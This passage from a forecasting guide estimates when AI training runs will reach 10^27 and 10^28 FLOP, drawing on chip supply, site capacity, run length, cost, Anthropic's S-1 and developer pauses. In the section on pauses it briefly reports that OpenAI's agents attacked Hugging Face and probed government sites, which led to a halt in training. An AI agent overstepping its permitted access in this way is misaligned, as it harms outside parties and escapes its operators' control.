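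With the same type of chip, utilisation and running time as Astra's, the 400,000 GPUs planned for its successor would give about 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP. The 5x trend from Grok 4 had already passed that level in October 2026, and Infobae notes that the run has no start date. A jump of that size would bring the record closer to the old trend but not back to it.

Some of the slowdown is probably real. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's total computing capacity grew by about 3x a year from 2023 to 2025. If OpenAI's internal forecasts correspond to about 12 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2027, they imply growth of 2.5x a year from 2025. Training runs can grow faster than the company's total capacity for a while by using a larger share of it, but not indefinitely. According to Epoch AI, growth in the computing power of new AI chips has also slowed, from about 6x a year in 2023 to 2.5x a year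 since 2024.

The training compute of OpenAI's largest models has grown at a similar pace to the company's total capacity. Epoch AI's table lists GPT-4.5 at 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, ten times GPT-4's figure after just under two years, or 3.2x a year. Astra then used 4.5 times as much compute as GPT-4.5 after 18 months, or 2.7x a year. On these figures, OpenAI has hardly slowed. The record for training compute appears to have stalled because xAI pushed it well above OpenAI's level in 2025, and OpenAI did not overtake xAI until September 2026.

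This evidence depends on a single revised estimate. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. With that figure, OpenAI's growth would accelerate sharply, from 1.8x a year up to GPT-4.5 to 5.9x a year afterwards. The newer figure is more plausible, but a growth rate between two models is weak evidence when revising one estimate can change it this much.

OpenAI's shift towards post-training, which made GPT-5 a smaller run than GPT-4.5, also held back growth. Each GPT model before GPT-5 was roughly 100 times as large as the one before, and Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI could have scaled up post-training further but chose not to because that would have taken longer and it was under pressure from competitors. A one-time delay like this doesn't imply that later models will also grow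 slowly.

The remaining possibility is that larger runs exist but have no public estimate. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that there would be about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. By September 2025 its table contained three (Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4). A total near 30 in January 2027 would mean that large runs had spread about as fast as expected, even though growth in the largest known run had slowed. A much smaller total could mean either that there were fewer large runs or that some had no public estimate, so a forecaster would have to check how many leading models had no compute figure.

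Missing estimates are unlikely to account for the whole slowdown. The record would be back on the 5x-a-year trend only if another developer had trained a model with more than three times the compute of Astra, OpenAI's largest run. The only published candidate is an Anthropic model older than Astra, which a forum post put at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, well short of that size. If that estimate is right, growth since Grok 4 was at least 2.3x a year, still less than half the trend rate.

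The compute record has probably grown by about 3x a year since GPT-4, with a slow stretch after Grok 4. Epoch AI's 5x is a poor test of this, because one new record that falls short barely changes a trend line fitted to several years of models. Growth from Astra at 1.7x, 3x or 5x a year gives 1.4, 2.1 or 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP by 31 May 2027. All three are above the threshold in the RAND question, so the main uncertainty there is whether anyone will release a new record run by then. The growth rate matters much more for predicting when a model with ten times Astra's compute would arrive, which is February 2028 at 5x a year, October 2028 at 3x, and late 2030 at 1.7x.

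## Checking a forecast against chips, time, money and developers' choices

The growth rates in the previous section will continue only if developers keep acquiring more computing power and using it to train single models. A forecaster can check this by asking how many chips are available, how long a training run can sensibly last, what it would cost, and whether a developer would want to do it.

### The parts of growth

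Training compute grows because developers use more chips, run them for longer and buy faster ones. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend line to each of these for models in the running top ten since 2018.

| Source of growth | Growth a year | 80% interval | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x | 27% |

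The three rates multiply to 3.6x a year, less than the 4.2x that Epoch AI measured directly for the same group. Developers disclose different facts about different models, so each rate comes from a different sample. For models with all three figures, the product grew by 4.3x a year. Better utilisation may also have contributed a small factor, perhaps 1.1x a year.

If runs stopped getting longer, more and faster chips alone would increase training compute about 2.4x a year. A tenfold rise would then take 32 months instead of 19. In another Epoch AI dataset, the performance of the leading AI supercomputers has grown at a similar rate, 2.5x a year since 2019.

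### How long a run can last

Run length has to stop growing at some point because waiting has advantages. A developer who starts a run today commits to today's chips and methods, while a rival who starts later can use better ones and still finish on the same day. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve about threefold a year, and that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing performance each year. Together, these make a day of training worth 4.05 times as much if the run starts a year later. For a fixed finishing date and budget, the value of a run that lasts L years is then proportional to:

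L × 4.05^(−L)

This is highest when L is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of 4.05, which is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI gives the same figure, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. It finds that the run length of frontier language models has grown by 1.4x a year since 2020, slightly slower than in its earlier sample, and expects the trend to reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029. Epoch AI gives little weight to growing budgets as another reason to wait, because developers can add new chips mid-run.

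Developers may end training runs well before the formula's optimum of 8.6 months. Extending a run from five months to 8.6 takes 72 per cent more computation but, by the formula, adds only 13 per cent to its value, and the developer has no new model to sell in the meantime.

Astra's training run was probably shorter than the trend implies. A trend that reaches 8.6 months in May 2027 would put frontier runs at about seven months in September 2026. Astra's estimated compute corresponds to only about 109 days under the assumptions used earlier. OpenAI could therefore get up to 2.4 times as much compute from the same chips by running them for 8.6 months. It could make that gain only once, and the run would have had to start by late July 2026 to leave 45 days between the end of training and a release by RAND's deadline.

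### Chips and sites in late 2026

Astra's cluster was small compared with the world's supply of chips. Its 100,000 or so GB200s are equivalent to about 250,000 H100s. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about eight times that much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The limit on a single run is the number of chips a developer can connect in one place.

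Several figures for Abilene, where OpenAI probably trained Astra, agree closely. Epoch AI puts the site at 250,000 H100-equivalents from December 2025 to at least late March 2026, which matches executives' remarks about 100,000 chips. Epoch AI projected 1.0 million H100-equivalents for November 2026, or about 400,000 GB200s. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) then estimated the site's power capacity in early November at 824 megawatts, enough for 394,000 GB200s at 2,090 watts per chip, including supporting equipment.

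The 400,000 GPUs that Nvidia's chief executive announced, according to PC Gamer, are therefore probably the total for the completed Abilene site, and most of them may already be running. This is uncertain because Epoch AI expects only about 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and a site can have power before it has chips.

Other American developers have sites of similar size. Colossus 2 has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI projected that Meta's Prometheus site would have about 1.0 million by October, and put New Carlisle, the Amazon site in Indiana that Anthropic uses, at about 820,000 by late June. New Carlisle draws more power than Colossus 2 but has less computing capacity because Amazon's Trainium2 chips perform fewer operations per watt. At 40 per cent utilisation and 16-bit precision, a training run using the whole of any one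 of these sites would reach 10^27 FLOP in 20 to 36 days.

In Epoch AI's projections, the largest sites grow little during most of 2027. The next big record comes in October, when Google's Goodnight site reaches 2.0 million H100-equivalents, and a site in Cedar Rapids reaches 3.5 million in November. A forecaster who extends the seven-month doubling time smoothly through 2027 would expect those chips too early.

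Hardware is a much tighter limit in China. Epoch AI puts Huawei's data centre in Horinger at roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, or 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2. Alibaba's site in Zhangbei had about 130,000 in January 2026. At 40 per cent utilisation, Zhangbei would need about 225 days for 10^27 FLOP, so a run there would have had to start by early September 2026 to meet RAND's deadline with the same 45-day gap. A Chinese developer could go faster by training in 8-bit numbers or renting chips abroad, but the hardware limit is another reason to think that the crowd's 55 per cent for non-US developers was too high.

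### Why one run gets only part of a company's compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five developers had for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025. Astra's cluster was equivalent to about one-seventh of OpenAI's total at that time. The last column shows how long each developer would have needed to perform 10^27 FLOP if it had used the same share of its own total, at 40 per cent utilisation.

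| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Days for 10^27 FLOP on one-seventh |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 117 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 129 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 172 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 206 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 333 |

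Other work takes up the rest of the capacity. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to answer customers' requests, and in 2024 it used most of its research compute for experiments. It also cannot easily combine all its chips for one training run, because they are spread across sites including Abilene and Microsoft data centres in Atlanta, Wisconsin and Arizona.

The share of OpenAI's computing power that goes to its largest training run may stay about the same. OpenAI's total computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. (The threefold growth mentioned earlier is in electrical power, which leaves out the improvement in chips.) Outside forecasts cited in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) imply it will roughly quadruple again in 2026, to about 7 million H100-equivalents. A run on 400,000 GB200s would again take about one-seventh of the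 total, so OpenAI could do it without taking a larger share from customers or experiments.

Growth like this can't last for many years. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and their compute has been growing faster than the total. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that start with 20 per cent and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's supply triples, would hold about 80 per cent within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the supply, and sustaining fourfold annual growth would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from about $1 trillion in 2027. This limit matters for forecasts of 2029 or 2030 but has little effect on forecasts for May 2027.

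### The ceiling for the next step

The figures already used for Astra also give the largest run that OpenAI could attempt next. At 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 40 per cent utilisation, 400,000 GB200s deliver 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s. A run of 10^28 FLOP would take 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or 289 days (about 9.5 months). That is slightly longer than the 8.6-month limit, within which the same chips would deliver 9 × 10^27 FLOP. The table shows what would change the result.

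| Arrangement | FLOP/s delivered | Days for 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 400,000 GB200s, 16-bit numbers, 40% utilisation | 4.0 × 10^20 | 289 |
| The same at 30% utilisation | 3.0 × 10^20 | 386 |
| Mostly 8-bit numbers, 1.5 times as fast overall | 6.0 × 10^20 | 193 |
| 400,000 chips twice as fast as the GB200 | 8.0 × 10^20 | 145 |
| Abilene linked to Microsoft's Atlanta and Wisconsin sites, 10% lost in the link | 7.8 × 10^20 | 148 |

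Lowering precision is the easiest of these changes because it needs no new hardware. The table uses an assumed gain of 1.5 times rather than the theoretical doubling.

A record training run on Nvidia's Rubin chips, the successors to the GB200's Blackwell generation, is much more likely in late 2027 or 2028 than before June 2027. Nvidia has begun shipping Rubin, but Epoch AI notes that the company had booked no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter. Very large numbers of the chips must then be installed and connected before a run lasting months can begin.

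Linking sites is possible but difficult. During training, all the chips must regularly combine their changes to the model's parameters, and they may stand idle while the data travels. Moving 80 terabytes between sites in 2.7 seconds, for example, requires a connection of about 240 terabits a second, and a pair of optical fibres carries only 30 to 70. Long-distance cables contain hundreds of pairs, so a developer could lease enough, but the 10 per cent loss in the table may be too low.

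The ceiling is much less restrictive for smaller thresholds. The same 400,000 chips would perform 10^27 FLOP in 29 days and three times Astra's total in 82 days. A run from 1 January to 16 April 2027, 45 days before RAND's deadline, could reach 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP. OpenAI would need several of the improvements in the table at once, or a run already well under way, to reach 10^28 FLOP by the same date.

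### What a run costs

Infobae's estimate of $500 million to $1 billion for Astra is based on a price of $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour, which may be too low. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. If OpenAI's capacity grew at a steady percentage rate that year, from 384,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents, its average capacity was about 900,000. That implies a price of about $2.07 per H100-equivalent hour, or $5.24 per GB200-hour. At that price, 109 days on 100,000 GB200s would cost about $1.4 billion. The true figure could be lower, because OpenAI's bill probably includes other services and older chips that cost more for the same work.

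Taking $2.50 and $5.24 as the low and high prices, the next steps would cost:

| Run on 400,000 GB200s | FLOP | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 109 days, as assumed for Astra | 3.8 × 10^27 | $2.6 to $5.5 billion |
| 289 days | 10^28 | $6.9 to $14.6 billion |

OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. The shorter run would take 5 to 11 per cent of that budget, which looks affordable. The longer one would take 14 to 29 per cent, a much harder choice for a company that also has to serve about a billion users. If the cost of record runs keeps rising by 3.5x a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a tenfold increase from Astra would take 22 months, ending in mid-2028.

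Buying a site costs far more than renting it for one run. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of New Carlisle at $35 billion and that of Colossus 2, once complete, at $58 billion. Owners can spread this cost over years of training and customer use, but someone has to commit the money long before a run starts.

### What Anthropic's filing reveals

Anthropic published its prospectus for a stock-market listing, known as an S-1, on 26 October 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*, the company reported $16.3 billion in revenue for the first half of the year and $8.95 billion in spending on compute and infrastructure, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. The net loss of $80.7 billion is a poor guide to whether the company can afford large runs, because $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge caused mainly by the rise in Anthropic's own value.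 The operating loss was $693 million.

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs fell from 201 to 55 per cent of revenue in a year, The Indian Express reports in *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. The company also had about $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), enough to pay for a 10^28 FLOP training run several times over.

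The filing is vaguer about individual runs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) quotes only its statement that frontier training takes weeks or months and costs many millions of dollars. If half of the $8.95 billion went to research and development, and final runs accounted for 10 to 23 per cent of that half, as at Denain and Wu's three companies, Anthropic spent roughly $0.4 to $1.0 billion on final runs in six months.

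At OpenAI's average price, a run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP would cost about $1.9 billion, which makes the forum post's guess that an Anthropic model reached that size somewhat doubtful. The guess could still be right, because Anthropic uses cheaper custom chips and may have done part of the training in 2025.

Money could become a tighter limit later. Anthropic has signed agreements for compute, chips and data centres worth up to $807 billion over the next decade, some of them conditional. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at five large cloud companies would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, which would leave them more dependent on savings and borrowing. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) describes a selloff in technology stocks and higher borrowing costs in October.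 Tighter financing would mostly affect unbuilt sites, so it should lower forecasts for 2028 more than those for mid-2027.

### Choosing a smaller run

A developer with enough chips and money may still prefer a smaller run. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because post-training had become a cheaper way to improve a model. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI did not apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 because post-training a larger model takes more time and compute for each experiment, and it needs high-quality training tasks that people have to design and collect. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023, so OpenAI was under pressure to release it soon. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, although Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a large model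 and then compressed it.

The saving was hard to repeat. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training compute would grow from 1 per cent of pre-training compute to 100 per cent in eight months, so Epoch AI did not expect the pace to last much more than a year.

Another discovery could make a smaller run attractive again, and forecasters would probably not hear of it in advance. Customer demand also favours smaller runs, because a developer cannot earn revenue from chips while it is using them for training. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of a GPU-hour had risen by about 30 per cent that year. But computing capacity kept growing while training runs stayed small, so a developer that decides to scale up can make a larger jump than its last few models suggest.

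### Pauses and withheld releases in 2026

Safety concerns gave developers a different reason to hold back in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that in August the company paused the reinforcement learning that prepared its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks and followed an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents in July. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. A press report quoted in *GPT 6* on 26 August said that Astra's release now depended on new safeguards and that OpenAI's leaders would not estimate the delay. The company released the model eight days later.

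A broader pause followed in September, when OpenAI stopped training its latest models and said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Because OpenAI gave no restart date, a forecaster should confirm that training has resumed before relying on the 400,000 chips at Abilene.

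Anthropic has delayed training too. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, the company disclosed in its S-1 that it had put off pre-training a new base model for more than a month while it strengthened its protection against theft. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks for the company's latest model and said he could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The summary of Johnson's article describes this as a delay to the model's release, but SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026), which carries the Associated Press story, says that Anthropic is delaying the training itself. It is also unclear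 whether this is the model mentioned in the S-1.

The case for largely ignoring these events is that the delays have been short compared with a year. If training compute grows by 3x to 5x a year, a six-week delay lowers the total on a given date by 12 to 17 per cent. Chips keep arriving during a pause, so the developer has more of them when it restarts. If Anthropic began pre-training on 11 January 2027, six weeks after the announcement, it would have 95 days until mid-April. At 40 per cent utilisation, it could reach 10^27 FLOP with about 310,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of New Carlisle's capacity. OpenAI could start as late as 1 March and still perform 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP at Abilene by mid-April. Other developers also have enough hardware to set a record while these two wait.

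Delays could still change the outcome, because the record moves in jumps and one missed release can turn a "yes" into a "no" even if the underlying trend has barely changed. Delays can also happen together, because one serious incident can make several companies or a government more cautious at the same time. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the best placed to set the next record, and both have stopped training more than once since the summer. In October, Mowshowitz read the S-1 as showing that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did, but Anthropic announced its own delay a month later. A six-week delay is almost a quarter of the time that was left on RAND's question at the start of December.

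The pauses so far justify only a small reduction in a forecast a full year ahead, because developers could make up most of the lost time. The reduction should be larger for RAND's question, which has less than six months left and counts only published models. A withheld release is a greater risk there than a pause, because OpenAI needs only about a month of computing at Abilene to reach 10^27 FLOP. If it decides not to release a finished model, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra, the public record would not change, however large the training run.

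## Putting a probability on a jump

Growth rates, hardware and money limit how large the next record run can be, but a forecaster still has to turn those limits into a probability. The main example is whether, by 31 December 2027, a developer will publish a model trained with at least 10^28 FLOP. The answer is "yes" if the developer or Epoch AI has published a training compute figure that high for such a model by 1 March 2028. Some inputs cannot be drawn from any data, so they are invented and each is marked as illustrative.

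### The formula

One method treats the base-10 logarithm of the record at the deadline as a bell curve centred on the trend. The probability that the record will reach k times its present level is then:

P = 1 − Φ((log10 k − m·t) / s)

- k is the multiple. Rounding Astra's 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP up to 10^27 makes k equal to 10 and its logarithm 1.
- m is the yearly growth in orders of magnitude, which is 0.70 for growth of 5x a year and 0.30 for 2x.
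- t is the time in years. Astra's release on 3 September 2026 was 1.325 years before the deadline.
- s is the spread, the standard deviation of the logarithm around the trend. If s is 0.4, the record has about a two-in-three chance of ending within a factor of 2.5 of the trend.
- Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. Φ(0) is 50 per cent and Φ(1) is 84 per cent.

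The numerator is the gap between the threshold and where the trend will be at the deadline. At 5x a year, the record rises by 0.926 orders of magnitude, which leaves a gap of 0.074. Dividing that by an illustrative spread of 0.4 gives 0.18, which corresponds to a probability of 43 per cent. The probability is below half because reaching 10^28 on time takes growth of about 5.7x a year, slightly faster than the trend. At 2x a year, the gap is 0.601, or 1.5 times the spread, and the probability is 7 per cent. Without rounding Astra's figure, the probabilities are 40 and 6 per cent.

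In a spreadsheet, the formula is =1-NORM.S.DIST((LOG10(k)-m*t)/s,TRUE).

### Choosing the spread

The spread should be based on how far the record has strayed from its trend in the past. To measure this, a forecaster takes the record on the first day of each month, finds how much it rose over the following 16 months (about the period the question covers), and calculates the standard deviation of those rises in orders of magnitude. The records from January 2020 to December 2026 contain 68 such 16-month windows. The average rise is 0.80 orders of magnitude and the standard deviation is 0.33.

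Because the windows overlap, they are equivalent to only about five independent observations, so the true spread could easily be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. The value of 0.4 includes a modest allowance for this uncertainty. Adding the full uncertainty of Epoch AI's estimates as well would make the spread too wide, because the past records are also estimates and their errors have already widened the measured spread.

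| Spread (s) | Growth of 5x a year | Growth of 3x a year | Growth of 2x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 36% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.4 | 43% | 18% | 7% |
| 0.6 | 45% | 27% | 16% |
| 0.8 | 46% | 32% | 23% |

The spread has little effect on the probability when the trend ends close to the threshold, but when the trend falls well short, a forecaster who is too sure of slow growth can end up calling a 10^28 run practically impossible.

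Forecasters have been too sure before. A Metaculus question asks how much larger the biggest model from a non-authoritarian country will be than the biggest from an authoritarian one on 1 January 2030. The 24 forecasters expected a difference of 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range of 5.4 × 10^24 to 2.7 × 10^26. Astra was already about 9 × 10^26 FLOP ahead of the largest Chinese model in Epoch AI's table, which is more than three times the top of the range, though the gap could still shrink by 2030.

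### Weighting fast and slow growth

The probabilities of 43 and 7 per cent assume that the forecaster knows the growth rate. In practice she has to decide how likely each rate is and average the results.

Heffernan argues that Astra is on the trend of 5x growth a year, because Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was released two years earlier with a twenty-fifth of the compute. But Llama was not the record when it came out, since the older Gemini Ultra had used more compute. Growth from Gemini Ultra to Astra was only 2.9x a year.

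Chip supply also suggests a slower rate. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that total AI computing capacity grew 2.6x over that year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. The record run can grow faster than the supply for a while, because OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If the record grew at 2.5x a year, the formula would give 12 per cent.

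There is little reason to add a scenario much faster than 5x. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, surveyed eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters" with strong records in forecasting tournaments. It asked how likely a threefold acceleration in "effective compute", which combines physical compute with better algorithms, was before 2029. The median answer was 20 per cent among the experts and 8 per cent among the superforecasters. Both groups thought a sharp acceleration in physical compute unlikely. The survey was a small pilot, so it deserves only a little weight.

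Illustrative weights of 40 per cent on growth of 5x a year and 60 per cent on 2x a year give a forecast of 21 per cent. The weighted geometric mean of the two rates is 2.9x a year, close to the growth since GPT-4. Moving ten percentage points of weight from one rate to the other changes the forecast by 3.6 points, so the weights don't need to be precise.

More elaborate versions of this method draw every uncertain input at random thousands of times. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) describes such a simulation for developers' chips and says that some of the input ranges are guesswork. For a single question with so little data, a simple calculation with two growth rates works nearly as well.

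### Correcting for hardware

The available hardware limits how large a run can be, which the formula doesn't take into account. If 45 days pass between the end of training and release, as with Grok 3, a run has to end by mid-November 2027 for the model to be released that year. A run of 10^28 FLOP on 400,000 GB200s takes 289 days with 16-bit numbers and 40 per cent utilisation, so OpenAI would have to start it by the end of January. With mostly 8-bit numbers, it could start in early May. SpaceXAI could also start in early May if it used all of Colossus 2 for one run for a little over six months. The much larger sites that Epoch AI expects in October and November 2027 would open too late to complete a run of this size by the deadline.

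A 10^28 run is therefore possible by the deadline, but a developer would have to use most of its best site to train one model for much of the year. Multiplying the forecast by an illustrative factor of 0.6 to account for this lowers it from 21 to 13 per cent. A much smaller factor would count limits on chip supply twice, because past growth rates already reflect past shortages. The factor should cover only what is unusual about 2027, mainly that the largest sites barely grow until October.

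Epoch AI made a similar correction in its 2025 projection of the number of large models. Its analysts found that their median and aggressive scenarios implied an unreasonable demand for electricity in 2030, so they cut the assumed investment.

### The disclosure discount

The last step is to multiply by the chance that a large enough run gets a public figure before someone settles the question.

| Chance of a public figure in time | Forecast |
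|---|---|
| 100% | 13% |
| 90% | 11% |
| 75% | 9% |
| 50% | 6% |

The discount should cover only increases in secrecy and late estimates. The growth rate already includes the past level of secrecy, because the trend comes entirely from models with compute figures. If developers had disclosed everything since 2020, the measured record might have been higher. Eight of the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of large runs had no figure, but multiplying the probability by about 75 per cent to account for them would count past secrecy twice.

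A model's compute estimate might come too late to count, but the risk is small. Astra had an estimate within 49 days, and a model published on the last day of 2027 would have 61 days to get one. An illustrative 90 per cent chance that the estimate arrives in time seems fair, and it brings the forecast to 11 per cent.

That was the forecast for September 2026. If Astra still holds the record on 1 December, only 1.08 years will remain. The formula then gives 27 per cent at 5x and 5 per cent at 2x, or 14 per cent with the same weights. The hardware and disclosure factors reduce this to 7 per cent. Counting growth only from 1 December may make the estimate slightly too low, because developers kept installing chips during the previous three months. But it matches how the spread was measured, using windows that began on ordinary days rather than on the day of a new record.

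### Why a smooth curve misleads

A bell curve poorly describes a record that stays flat and then jumps. The record did not change in 31 of the 78 six-month windows since 2020, but the formula assigns no extra probability to "no change". It also allows the record to fall, which can happen only if Epoch AI revises an estimate. With growth of 2x a year and a spread of 0.4, the formula gives a 16 per cent chance of a fall between September 2026 and the end of 2027.

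In the data, the spread is almost the same over six months (0.34) as over 16 months (0.33). If the record wandered at random, the spread would be about 1.6 times as large over the longer period. It probably doesn't grow because a long wait tends to end in a big jump, which brings the record back towards the trend. A forecaster can therefore use a similar spread for both horizons.

Extrapolating from a single product line is even riskier. GPT-5 fell far short of the 10^27 FLOP that Transformer extrapolated from earlier GPT models, and a forecaster could not have anticipated the shortfall by choosing a different value of s.

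### Naming the candidate runs

Another approach is to list the runs that could cross the threshold and estimate each one's chance of doing so. To count, a run has to finish in time, be large enough, become public before the deadline and get a compute figure. Each percentage in the table is illustrative and assumes the steps to its left have succeeded.

| Candidate | Finishes by mid-November 2027 | Uses at least 10^28 FLOP | Published by 31 December | Gets a figure | All four |
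|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, about 400,000 GPUs at Abilene | 80% | 8% | 75% | 90% | 4.3% |
| SpaceXAI, Colossus 2 | 70% | 4% | 90% | 90% | 2.3% |
| Google DeepMind, several sites | 80% | 3% | 90% | 70% | 1.5% |
| Anthropic, several sites | 80% | 2% | 75% | 70% | 0.8% |
| Anyone else | | | | | 0.5% |

To combine the rows, the forecaster multiplies the chances that each candidate fails and subtracts the product from 1, which gives 9 per cent. The trend method gave 7 per cent in December, so a reasonable forecast is about 8 per cent. The two results do not independently confirm each other, since the same person chose both sets of inputs with the same hardware figures in mind.

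The main uncertainty in the table is how much compute each developer will use. All four will probably finish a large model in 2027, but few are likely to use 10^28 FLOP to train it. Better information about OpenAI's plans for Abilene would therefore improve the forecast more than a more precise growth rate would. A full discount for disclosure is appropriate here, because the probabilities in the other columns describe what developers do rather than what the public record shows.

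Rumours can suggest candidates. *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, repeats a leaker's claim that OpenAI was preparing its largest pre-training run yet, code-named Doug, and would release the model by November 2026. The leaker also said that Astra would come out in August, which was wrong by only three days. But a commentator quoted in the article thinks OpenAI would probably use Nvidia's Rubin chips for Doug, and those almost certainly began shipping too late for a record model to come out by November. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI's newest model in early December was GPT-6.2 Astra. It is unclear whether that model is related to Doug. At most, the rumour justifies giving OpenAI 8 per cent rather than 7.

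### A tenfold rise in six months

For a tenfold rise in any six months, the formula gives a probability of 5 per cent if compute grows 5x a year and 2 per cent if it grows 2x, or 3 per cent with the same weights. Historically, one six-month window in 78 had such a rise. With Astra as the starting point in December 2026, hardware makes a tenfold rise even less likely, because a developer would need to have a run of about 10^28 FLOP well under way already, so a probability of about 1 per cent seems right.

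The non-US half of RAND's question is similar. Even if the non-US record were already 10^26 FLOP, it would have to rise tenfold in the same six months. The spread may be wider there because outsiders know less about Chinese runs, so a forecast of a few per cent is reasonable.

### Barely passing 10^27

The US half needs a rise of only 6 per cent over Astra, and the formula fails here. Starting on 1 December, it gives a probability of 69 per cent, but nearly all of the remaining 31 per cent is for a fall in the record, which is impossible because a record can only rise or stay the same. Counting past windows is a better check. A new record beat the old one by at least 6 per cent in 46 of the 78 six-month windows, or 59 per cent.

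The chance is probably higher now than history suggests, because several developers can do 10^27 FLOP in about a month. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a developer publishing a large enough model by 31 May 2027 and getting a compute figure for it is 60 per cent for OpenAI, 45 for SpaceXAI, 40 for Google DeepMind, 35 for Anthropic and 25 for Meta. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one developer does both is 94 per cent.

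The developers' chances of publishing are not independent, though, because one serious incident could stop every release at once. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a halt in which nobody publishes, and each developer's overall chance stays the same, the combined figure falls to 86 per cent. This correlation matters much less for the 10^28 question, because two successes are very unlikely anyway.

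A forecast of about 85 per cent therefore looks reasonable, but the deciding model may already be out. thezvi mentions in *AI #196* that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If OpenAI built that model on Astra, its total training compute could already exceed 10^27. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is another possibility. Bogaart and colleagues report that it set a new record of 174 on Epoch AI's capability index, although a high score is only weak evidence about compute. Under the RAND Forecasting Initiative's rules, a qualifying estimate for either model would leave forecasts made in December unscored.

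### Mistakes to look for

The easiest mistake to make is counting disclosure twice. Apart from the problem with the trend, this happens when someone discounts a crowd forecast for secrecy. The rules of RAND's question depend on a published figure, so the crowd was already predicting whether one would appear, and its 81 per cent needs no further discount.

The announcement of a cluster also doesn't show that a training run has been completed. Infobae points out that Nvidia's forecast of a run on 400,000 GPUs gives neither a start date nor a length, and that the estimate of 1.2 gigawatts for the run depends on an assumption about the type of server. Even once installed, chips are used mostly for work other than such runs. In the candidate table, an announcement should therefore raise the probability that a run is large enough, but by much less than the size of the cluster suggests.

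Finally, a forecaster can rely too heavily on one company's claims. Axios, PC Gamer and Infobae all report more than 100,000 GPUs for Astra, but the number comes from OpenAI and its supplier, which both benefit from looking large. The claim is probably true, since it fits Epoch AI's independent figures for Abilene. The figure of 400,000 GPUs has similar support as the size of the site, but none as the size of a training run. A forecaster can test for this reliance by removing everything that one company has said and checking how much the forecast changes.

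### Updating on news

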